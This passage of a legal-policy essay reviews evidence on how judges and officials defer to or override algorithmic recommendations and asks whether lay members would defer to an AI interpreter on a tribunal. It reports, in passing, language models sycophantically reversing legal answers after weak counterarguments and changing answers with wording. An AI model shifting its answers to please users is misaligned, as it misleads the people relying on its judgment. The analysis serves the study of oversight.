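Judges' treatment of young defendants explains part of this result. Young defendants had high scores because young people reoffend more, but Virginia's judges often gave them lenient sentences, following a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for mercy. After the reform, the chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 15 points.

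A judge who shows this leniency because she thinks a 19-year-old less culpable than a 40-year-old is pursuing a goal that the risk score leaves out. She has not misjudged the risk, though a researcher who counted only reoffending would treat her leniency as a mistake. In the published article, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence to the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences. Whether the departures improved sentencing therefore depends on how much youth should matter.

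Other departures are harder to defend. In the courts where the score had the most influence, racial disparities in sentencing grew, partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants than towards black defendants with the same score.

#### Following a recommendation for protection

Virginia also introduced a score for sex offenders, which could only authorise longer sentences. Average sentences nevertheless fell afterwards. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges politically. If a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, she can point to his official low-risk rating.

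In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found better evidence for a similar effect among bail judges. She used a natural experiment in which judges received explicit recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks this happened because the recommendations reduced the judges' liability for mistakes.

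A judge who follows a recommendation for this reason is not deferring in the sense used here. She may have wanted to release the defendant all along, and the recommendation lets her do so. Polish professional judges could use their lay colleagues in a similar way, by explaining that the lay judges had outvoted them.

### Why frequent overrides do not show good review

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign in this research that judges rely too much on algorithms, and they think it should calm fears of automation bias. But automation bias means accepting wrong recommendations, and an official who overrides many recommendations can still accept most of the wrong ones.

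Suppose an algorithm is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and two officials each override it in 25.

| | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Errors in the final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official who can often spot mistakes | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Official who overrides at random | 5 | 20 | 35 |

Both officials override 25% of the algorithm's recommendations. The first official's overrides reduce the number of errors from 20 to 15, while the second's raise it to 35 and leave three quarters of the algorithm's original errors uncorrected.

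Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a similar contrast among real bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one because she releases fewer people. The economists therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so outcomes under lenient judges helped show how people detained by stricter judges would probably have behaved if released.

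About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides no better than random. On average, their discretion increased misconduct before trial (missed court dates and new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

The better and worse judges had similar years of experience, and they overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A court that monitored only override rates could not have told them apart. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse ones attached more to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another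 defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release.

Virginia's judges were pursuing other goals, but the worse bail judges are less likely to have done so, because the law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct. The economists also found similar results for defendants of different ages and for different kinds of charge. Stevenson and Doleac still suspect that reluctance to jail young people affects bail decisions too, and the legal restriction cannot rule this out.

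Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city would have done better to follow the algorithm, while in Dane County relying on the formula alone would have been unnecessarily harsh. The two places used different tools, and the researchers used different methods. An override rate of 30%, for example, could therefore be too high in one court and too low in another.

### A software fault at a child-welfare hotline

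In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm accidentally gave officials some wrong recommendations about reports of child abuse. This created an opportunity to study whether officials notice a machine's mistakes, because it would be unethical for a researcher to show them wrong recommendations about such reports deliberately.

Workers at the county's hotline decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that displays a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the children will later be removed from home or become the subject of another report. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the tool marked the report for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it. The county later discovered that a fault had caused some inputs to be miscalculated, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score.

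De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with the correct ones, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. The tool influenced workers' decisions. They investigated about 45% of reports in both periods, but among reports that deserved the mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They did not always follow the label, however, and investigated only 66% of the reports that displayed it.

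Workers departed from the label more often when it was wrong. They investigated 57% of labelled reports whose correct score would not have triggered the label. The difference was larger when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others.

The outcomes of these investigations suggest that the workers were right. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether the family needs services. Among investigated families in this range, more than half of those with underestimated scores received services, compared with 15% of the others. Workers were worse at noticing overestimated scores, except at the very top of the scale.

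De-Arteaga and colleagues mention several conditions that probably helped the workers. They heard the call and could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. They also had experience of deciding without a score, and it is uncertain whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. A lay member who had always worked with an AI interpreter would be more like those later hires.

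The fault also produced mistakes that were unusually easy to catch. If the tool counted no earlier reports and the file contained four, the worker could find the error just by reading the file. An AI interpreter could be given the right text and still misread what it requires, and a lay member could not discover that by looking up a record.

Even professional officials catch some mistakes more reliably than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on sentencing in Maryland, where human errors had made some recommendations wrong. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow those that were mistakenly too low for violent offences.

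### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, surveyed 40 such policies. He argues that the policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies expect of them.

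If Green is right, requiring human review may do harm as well as fail to help, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and answer its critics by pointing to the official who signs the decisions. Part of the problem is practical, since reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule, according to Green's comments in the Financial Times, reproduced on the university's news page, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025).

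The bail study supports him, since most of the judges had legal authority to correct the algorithm and used that authority badly. The best evidence against his view comes from the Allegheny hotline, where workers detected many of the tool's mistakes, even though overriding it sometimes required a supervisor's approval. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that their results highlight the risks of full automation, although many of the wrong scores were only slightly off.

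This reply shows that oversight can work, which refutes the claim that people are incapable of it. It does not justify a rule that merely gives a human the final decision, because such a rule may not provide what the hotline workers had, which was their own source of information and the knowledge of how to use it. One successful agency also doesn't show that most oversight works. Green's argument is therefore strongest as a demand that an agency, before relying on its reviewers, test whether they correct more mistakes than they introduce.

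If an algorithm is less accurate than the people who review its recommendations, and they cannot correct it, the agency can stop using it instead of automating the decision. Judges, for example, decided bail before risk scores existed.

### Language models in court

The research on risk scores does not show how judges treat drafts or legal interpretations from a language model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left document drafting out of their review. They chose risk scores because reoffending and missed court dates give researchers a fairly clear standard, while the legal correctness of an opinion is hard to measure.

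Ben-Michael and colleagues tested Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on the Dane County cases. They gave it the same information that the PSA uses and asked whether each person should receive cash bail. Its answers were harsher than the judge's decisions and would have led to more unnecessary bail. The test compares a judge with a model that is now out of date. It does not measure deference, because no judge saw the model's answers.

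In October 2025, two American federal judges told Senator Charles Grassley that members of their staff had used language models in preparing court orders. The orders contained errors, and the judges had already withdrawn or replaced them. These cases show that a judge can sign an order without catching a model's mistakes. They do not show how often this happens, because people notice signed orders with obvious mistakes but not drafts that a judge corrected before signing.

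The amount that judges change a model's draft would not show how much they defer to it. A judge might rewrite every paragraph but keep the model's reading of the statute, or reverse the result by changing one word. A judge who keeps the model's conclusion might also have reached it alone, as the Dane County judge did in 70% of cases. A court could measure the draft's influence by giving judges one in a random half of cases and comparing the rulings, but it would still need an independent way to assess which rulings were better.

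### The European rules on human oversight

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act classifies as high-risk any AI system meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. The Act's introductory recitals add that such tools may support judges but that a human must make the final decision.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

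These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed them. The regulation came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). For systems listed in Annex III, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

The Act goes further than requiring a human to sign the decision, since it requires training and a system that people can understand. But a judge who knows about automation bias may still be unable to tell which of the system's answers is wrong. The bail judges clearly knew they could disagree with their algorithm, since they often overrode it, but about 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they did.

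Under Article 26, a mixed court that used such a system would also have to train its lay assessors to oversee it or leave the oversight to the professional judge. A lay assessor could vote to reject the system's reading of the law but would usually lack the training to check it.

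## Would lay members defer to an AI interpreter?

A hypothetical tribunal has two lay members and one AI interpreter, each with one vote. It decides only what a fixed founding text requires, for example whether an association's charter lets its council postpone an election. One lay member chairs, and the interpreter gives its reading with reasons and answers questions. Two votes decide, so the lay members can overrule the interpreter only if they agree.

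No court or arbitration body appears to use a panel that combines lay members with an AI interpreter. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* mentions AI arbitration platforms, including one from the American Arbitration Association, but these don't put lay members on a panel with an AI. At a mock trial at the UNC School of Law, three AI systems served as the jury, with no lay members beside them, and all found that the prosecution had not proved its case.

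The law might not recognise such a tribunal's rulings either. Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, asks whether English law should enforce a fully autonomous AI system's decision in a construction dispute, and argues that adjudication is a human practice of responsible judgment. Having a majority of lay members would meet that objection formally, but not in practice if they always followed the AI interpreter.

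### The nearest experiment

The closest test comes from Japan, where lay judges decide criminal cases with professionals. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, asked people online to sentence a defendant who had killed a relative, on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). Half the participants read that an experienced judge favoured prison and an AI system trained on case law favoured a suspended sentence, and the other half read the reverse.

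It made no significant difference which of the two favoured prison, in either of two experiments with 787 and 860 people in the analysis. The facts of the case mattered much more. In the first experiment, the average fell from 5.2 to 3.4 when the victim had subjected the defendant to domestic violence.

The participants therefore showed no preference for the judge over the machine, but we can't tell how far they deferred to either. Suppose someone would choose 4 on her own. If she moves one point towards each adviser, the two moves cancel out and she ends at 4, as if she had ignored both. To tell these cases apart, the study needed one group that heard only the judge and another that heard only the AI. The researchers also excluded more than half of the participants for failing attention checks, and nobody discussed the case with anyone else.

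This leaves room for three different predictions about the hypothetical tribunal.

### The case for more deference

An AI interpreter would probably outperform a lay member by more than a judge outperforms an assessor. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked lay people, experienced lawyers and language models to predict it from the rest of the document. Lay people were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Lawyers were right 59% of the time and the models 88%. On this task, the models' lead over lay people was about four times the lawyers' lead.

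A lay member who knew these figures would have good reason to defer to the model. Suppose each question has four possible answers, and everyone's errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers. When two lay readers agree with each other but not with the model, the model is still right about 67% of the time and the readers are right about 27% of the time.

Lay members who did not know the figures might defer to the interpreter because its arguments are persuasive. Coan and Surden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, warn that a model's confident and convincing prose can hide the value choices behind its answer. The quality of the prose is also a poor guide to the quality of the legal reasoning. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The examiners said that the most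 advanced models' rulings could look professionally drafted to non-experts, but the accuracy of legal reasoning across all the models was below 40%.

The interpreter would also deal only with what the law requires, the kind of question on which German assessors seem to defer most. An assessor in a criminal court may believe that she is as good as the judge at recognising a frightened witness, but she would have few chances to feel that she knows better in a tribunal that only interprets a text.

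### The case for less deference

A good deal of a presiding judge's influence comes from things other than being right, such as professional rank and the prospect of sitting with the same lay members again. An AI interpreter has no professional rank and will not remember at a later hearing that a lay member was difficult. A lay member can also ask it to explain the same clause five times without embarrassment.

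According to Rennig (2001), in *Influence of Lay Assessors and Giving Reasons for the Judgement*, outvoted German judges can undermine a judgment through the reasons they write for it. A lay member who outvotes an AI interpreter also need not fear such sabotage, because a machine would have no wounded pride to act on.

Lay members might even find the interpreter too easy to persuade. Coan and Surden put the questions from two United States Supreme Court cases, on abortion and on race in university admissions, to the language models GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both since replaced by newer versions. Both models reversed their answers in every case after reading counterarguments that a first-year law student could have produced. The researchers link this to "sycophancy", a model's tendency to fit its answers to what the user seems to want.

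If an interpreter gave way like this, the tribunal would record almost no dissent even though the lay members had prevailed. Researchers who counted only dissents could easily conclude that the lay members were very deferential. The rulings would not be better, however, because the interpreter would probably abandon a correct reading as readily as a wrong one. Coan and Surden describe their test as a simple illustration, and current models may change their answers less readily.

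### The case for a difference in kind

Perhaps the amount of deference matters less than the possibility of one AI interpreter sitting on every panel in a network of tribunals. By contrast, 93 different professional judges sat in the Gothenburg cases that researchers studied.

Suppose 100 panels face the same question about the founding text. If each has a different judge, and each judge independently has a 10% chance of misreading the text, about ten panels will hear the wrong reading. Their rulings will conflict with the others, and a higher court can settle the point. If a single AI interpreter serves all the panels and misreads 10% of questions, all 100 panels will hear the wrong reading on one question in ten, and none will on the rest. The average number of errors is the same, but no conflicting rulings will expose them unless lay members on some panels reject the reading.

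When an assessor defers to a mistaken judge, the error usually affects one case, but if lay members on many panels defer to the same AI interpreter, its mistake could become the settled meaning of the text. Later panels might then take 100 unanimous rulings as strong support for that reading, even though they all repeated the same error.

### Which causes of deference would carry over

An AI interpreter would share some of a professional judge's sources of status. It has no age, gender or social background, but it can have a reputation for legal ability, and status characteristics theory gives most weight to that kind of characteristic. Sociologists developed the theory for groups of people, though, so it may not extend to a machine.

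An AI interpreter would create a new kind of unequal information. All three members can read the founding text, but the lay members cannot inspect what the interpreter learned in training. If it stated that texts of this kind usually give a council a certain power, the lay members would find that claim as hard to check as a judge's account of the usual sentence for a crime.

Whoever writes the question for the interpreter would take over the presiding judge's control of the discussion. Coan and Surden told models to decide as originalists, who follow the public meaning a text had when it was adopted. In one instruction they said little more than that, and in another they explained at length what to do when the original meaning is unclear. The models' answers varied a great deal with such instructions. A court official who drafted the question could therefore have much of a presiding judge's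 influence without sitting on the panel.

The two lay members would still want to agree with each other, even though neither has a reason to be polite to a machine. A member who is alone in her doubts still prolongs the deliberation for her colleague, and dissent aversion could keep her from speaking up, as it does in a mixed court.

An AI interpreter's warning that a decision would be overturned on appeal could influence lay members more than the same warning from a judge. If the higher tribunal used the same system, the interpreter could predict that tribunal's answer very accurately, and the lay members would have little hope of defending their view there. The warning would carry less weight if only human judges heard the appeal.

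Deference from people who readily accept authority probably carries over too, because they might see the interpreter as speaking for the institution that installed it. Kulcsár thought Hungarian lay judges were passive because the professional judge was responsible for the judgment. That cause has no clear counterpart here, since a machine can't take responsibility. This might make lay members think harder, but the interpreter can also give them an excuse, as lenient recommendations apparently did for American bail judges.

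Differences in knowledge would probably still lead lay members to defer to an AI interpreter, but personal relations would have less influence than they do with a professional judge. Lay members would therefore be more likely to defer on technical points and argue more openly about everything else, although nobody has tested this on a real panel.

### How often would two lay members stop an error?

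Suppose the interpreter gives a wrong ruling and each lay member independently rejects it with probability *r*. Both must reject it to overrule the interpreter, and the chance of that is r². If they discuss the ruling first, a lone doubter may persuade the other. If she succeeds with probability *a*, and two doubters always hold firm, the panel rejects the ruling with probability

r² + 2r(1 − r)a

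| Chance that each lay member rejects the wrong ruling | Panel rejects it, no discussion | Lone doubter persuades the other 20% of the time | Lone doubter persuades the other 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 2.15% | 5% |
| 30% | 9% | 17.4% | 30% |
| 70% | 49% | 57.4% | 70% |

Even fairly sceptical lay members would let most errors through if they never talked to each other. With discussion, they would do as well as one independent person only if a lone doubter persuaded the others half the time. Rennig's account of German courts suggests that a lone doubter would succeed less often than that, because he thinks an assessor in the minority is more likely to be convinced than to convince the others.

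The two lay members may also tend to notice the same errors, since some errors are more obvious than others. Without discussion, the panel's chance of rejecting a wrong ruling would then lie between *r*² and *r*.

#### Rejecting correct rulings

Lay members who reject more rulings will also reject some correct ones. Let *w* be the chance that each of them does this, and *A* the chance that the interpreter is right. If the text has only two possible readings and the members do not discuss them, the panel is right with probability

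A(1 − w²) + (1 − A)r²

The table assumes that the interpreter is right 90% of the time.

| Each member rejects a wrong ruling | Each member rejects a correct ruling | Panel is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 89.8% |
| 30% | 5% | 90.7% |
| 30% | 30% | 82.8% |
| 70% | 10% | 94.0% |

The lay members improve on an interpreter with accuracy *A* only if their chance of rejecting a wrong ruling, *r*, is more than √(A/(1 − A)) times their chance of rejecting a correct one, *w*. If the interpreter is right 90% of the time, *r* must be more than three times *w*. If it is right 60% of the time, *r* must be more than about 1.22 times *w*.

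Discussion can make a panel more or less accurate, depending on whether good objections are more convincing than bad ones. The members in the table's second row reject 30% of wrong rulings and 5% of correct ones. If a lone doubter persuades her colleague half the time, whether or not she is right, the panel's accuracy falls from 90.7% to 88.5%. If she persuades her colleague half the time when she is right but only a tenth of the time when she is wrong, accuracy rises to 91.9%.

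### When deference would be a mistake

How much lay members should defer depends on how reliably language models interpret legal texts. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) asked 15 models whether an insurance policy covered the loss in each of 138 scenarios, wording each question in nine ways. Changing the wording changed the model's answer at least once in 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. Someone who wanted a particular result could therefore try different wordings until the model gave it.

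That figure exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some of the nine wordings would confuse a person, such as the one that asks whether the reader disagrees with the statement that John is not covered. But even without the four wordings that most often produced an answer different from the rest, the models were consistent in only a third of the combinations. Most of the models were also small or had little training after the first stage. GPT-4, the most extensively trained, gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings in about half of the scenarios.

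Newer models do better on consistency. Purushothama and colleagues describe a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, which found that GPT-5's answers were relatively robust to changes of wording when it used step-by-step reasoning, but still did not closely match people's. *Speaking of Language* (2026) also reports that leading models still sometimes give an implausible answer to a yes-or-no question. A more consistent interpreter is not necessarily safer, because it could give every panel the same wrong answer however the question is worded.

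#### Ordinary meaning

Courts in some legal systems interpret a text as ordinary speakers of the language would understand it, so a lay member's own reading is evidence of what the text means. In one of the insurance scenarios, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. GPT-4's output strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of the people who read the scenario thought she was covered.

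If ordinary understanding is the standard, GPT-4 was wrong by definition, and lay members who deferred to it would have replaced the right answer with a wrong one. Since 17% of people agreed with GPT-4, the chance that two randomly chosen lay members would both initially disagree with it is 0.83², or 69%.

Such disputes may not be rare. With the best wording, and a cutoff chosen to fit the human answers, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of people in 83% of the scenarios. Lay members might therefore start out disagreeing with a similar interpreter much more often than the 4–5% that Glöckner and Landsberg found in German courts. The comparison is rough because the scenarios test the boundaries of a policy's wording, while most German trials are routine.

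#### Clear rules and unusual texts

Models do better where a rule settles the answer. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy for the defendant did not, while the reverse was true of the judges. In a later lecture, Posner described another experiment, which tested how judges and AI models decide which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School, the judges gave inconsistent answers and made some errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes.

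Deference on such points seems sensible if the text does contain a clear rule, but less so where following the rule would be unjust. The bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes Posner and Saran's view that human judges' ability to depart from a rule when it produces bad results is a strength. Lay members who deferred to the interpreter would give up that ability.

Arbel and Hoffman found another weak point. Their models were nearly always right when the missing term was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. They attribute about two thirds of the models' success to general expectations about how deals work, and one third to the particular contract's language.

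A founding text may be unusual on purpose. For example, the founders of a cooperative might have given new members more votes than old ones because of a quarrel that everyone there still remembers. An AI interpreter that relied on what such charters normally provide could misread the unusual clauses. The lay members might know the history, and if so, they should be slower to defer. The models in the study still did better than every human group on unusual terms, but the people in those groups had no prior connection to the contracts.

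#### Texts with no single answer

Some questions about a founding text may have no single correct answer. Coan and Surden asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus whether the governor of Colorado could stay in someone's house without permission under the Third Amendment, which restricts the quartering of soldiers in private homes. The models reached opposite conclusions, partly because only one applied the word "soldier" literally. Both arguments were coherent, but neither made the choice of method obvious to the user.

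*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) examines how language models deal with ambiguous terms, including whether an ambulance is a "vehicle" in a park that bans vehicles. A lay member who defers to an AI interpreter on such a question accepts a choice about the rule's purpose, perhaps without knowing that there was one. When Coan and Surden asked for several perspectives instead of a decision, both models set out competing readings. Requiring an AI interpreter to do this before voting would at least show the lay members that they had a choice to make.

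### Remedies and the evidence for them

#### Written opinions before the interpreter speaks

This remedy has the best experimental support, although in some tests recording a first opinion made people resist correct advice as well as wrong advice. It can therefore raise both *r* and *w*, so it improves rulings only if the lay members are good enough at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

If two lay members exchanged their notes before hearing the interpreter, each would also know at once whether the other agreed. German assessors seem to need such an ally.

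#### A larger lay majority

German assessors had the most influence where they clearly outnumbered the professionals, but adding lay members would not always help. Suppose that four lay members sit with the interpreter and three of them must reject a ruling to overturn it. If they vote without discussion and each rejects 70% of wrong rulings, the panel would stop 65% of them, compared with 49% on the smaller panel. If each rejects 30%, it would stop 8.4% instead of 9%, and if each rejects 5%, it would stop 0.05% instead of 0.25%. The larger panel does better only when each member rejects more than a third of wrong rulings, so adding members who usually defer would let more wrong rulings through.

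#### Access to the full record

Reading the case file may help German lay judges to prevail, and Machura notes that the leading commentary on German criminal procedure and a series of higher court rulings favour letting them read it. With an AI interpreter, the file should also contain the exact question it received and its answers to rewordings of that question. Lay members could then see, without legal training, whether the ruling depended on the wording. This check would not expose an error that the system repeats under every wording.

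#### A second interpreter or human counsel

Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* argues that panels of several models would average out the models' individual leanings. Averaging helps only with leanings that differ between models. If two interpreters were each wrong in 10% of cases, both would be wrong in 1% of cases if their errors were independent, but in 8% if they shared four fifths of their errors.

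The evidence on shared errors is mixed. Arbel and Hoffman found that differently trained models kept giving the same answer. The two models in Coan and Surden's simulation were also very consistent with each other, but they disagreed about the Third Amendment. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, treats the choice of a model as an exercise of legal judgment. A second interpreter would therefore be most useful when it disagrees with the first, because that would show the lay members that the question is open. Its agreement would be much weaker evidence that the ruling is right.

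A human lawyer who had to argue against the interpreter's reading might be less likely to share its errors, and could help a hesitant lay member put her objection into words. No one has tested this directly on a panel with a machine. The risk is that the lay members might start deferring to the lawyer instead.

#### Published dissents

Published dissents are most valuable when one interpreter serves many panels. Suppose the interpreter gives the same wrong reading to 100 panels, each with two lay members who must both reject the reading to overrule it. If each lay member rejects it 5% of the time, without discussion, there is only a 22% chance that even one panel overrules it. But about ten of the 200 lay members would vote against it, and anyone who collected their dissents could see that something might be wrong.

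The warning is useful only if wrong readings attract more dissents than correct ones. If lay members reject 30% of wrong readings and 5% of correct ones, a wrong reading would produce about 60 dissents and a correct one about 10. If four in five dissenters kept quiet, as they may in Sweden, the numbers would fall to 12 and 2, which are still easy to tell apart. If lay members reject both kinds equally often, the number of dissents would not help distinguish wrong readings from correct ones.

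Someone must also write the reasons when the lay members outvote the interpreter. Machura mentions proposals that German assessors should routinely sign the written judgment, or at least a summary of its main reasoning drafted straight after the deliberation. The interpreter would be the obvious drafter on the hypothetical tribunal because it writes quickly and well, but the lay majority would then depend on the member it outvoted to explain its decision. It would be safer for a human clerk to draft the reasons.

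### An experiment to decide between the positions

An experiment would need rulings known to be right or wrong, and Arbel and Hoffman's method can supply them. Researchers could take the charters of real clubs and cooperatives, remove a clause from each, and describe a dispute that the clause would have settled, so that the removed clause gives the correct answer. Some of the clauses should be unusual, because models were least reliable on unusual terms.

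The panels could otherwise follow the design outlined earlier, in which two lay people record private answers and then receive the same reading, labelled as coming from an AI system, a professional judge or another lay member. A quarter of the readings would be wrong, and the source of the reading would hold the panel's third vote. If the lay people also answered privately again just before their discussion, the researchers could estimate *r*, *w* and *a* separately for each source.

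If people defer more to the AI interpreter than to a judge, they should abandon their first answers, including correct ones, more often under the AI label, and less often if they defer less. To test whether rank and personal relations explain the difference, half of the judge panels could meet the judge in person and expect to sit with the judge again, while the others receive only a written reading. If rank and personal relations do explain it, deference to the judge should be much stronger in person than on paper.

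The claim that an AI interpreter differs in kind from a professional judge could be true even if people defer equally to both, so it needs a separate test. Researchers would send the same wrong reading to several series of panels and let each panel see the earlier rulings in its series. In half of the series, panels would also see every earlier dissent. If people treat earlier unanimity as confirmation, later panels should reject the reading less often. Seeing the dissents should slow or reverse that decline.

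The researchers would need about 350 answers to wrong readings for each source to distinguish a 30% rejection rate from a 40% rate. If each person saw two wrong readings, that would mean at least 175 people per source, and more in practice because members of the same panel influence each other. Strangers who meet for an afternoon can't reproduce years of service together, so it would be worth repeating the experiment with serving assessors over several months. Equal results for the judge and the AI would be more informative than they were in Japan, because the panels that hear the same reading from a lay person would show how much people change their views without an expert to defer to.
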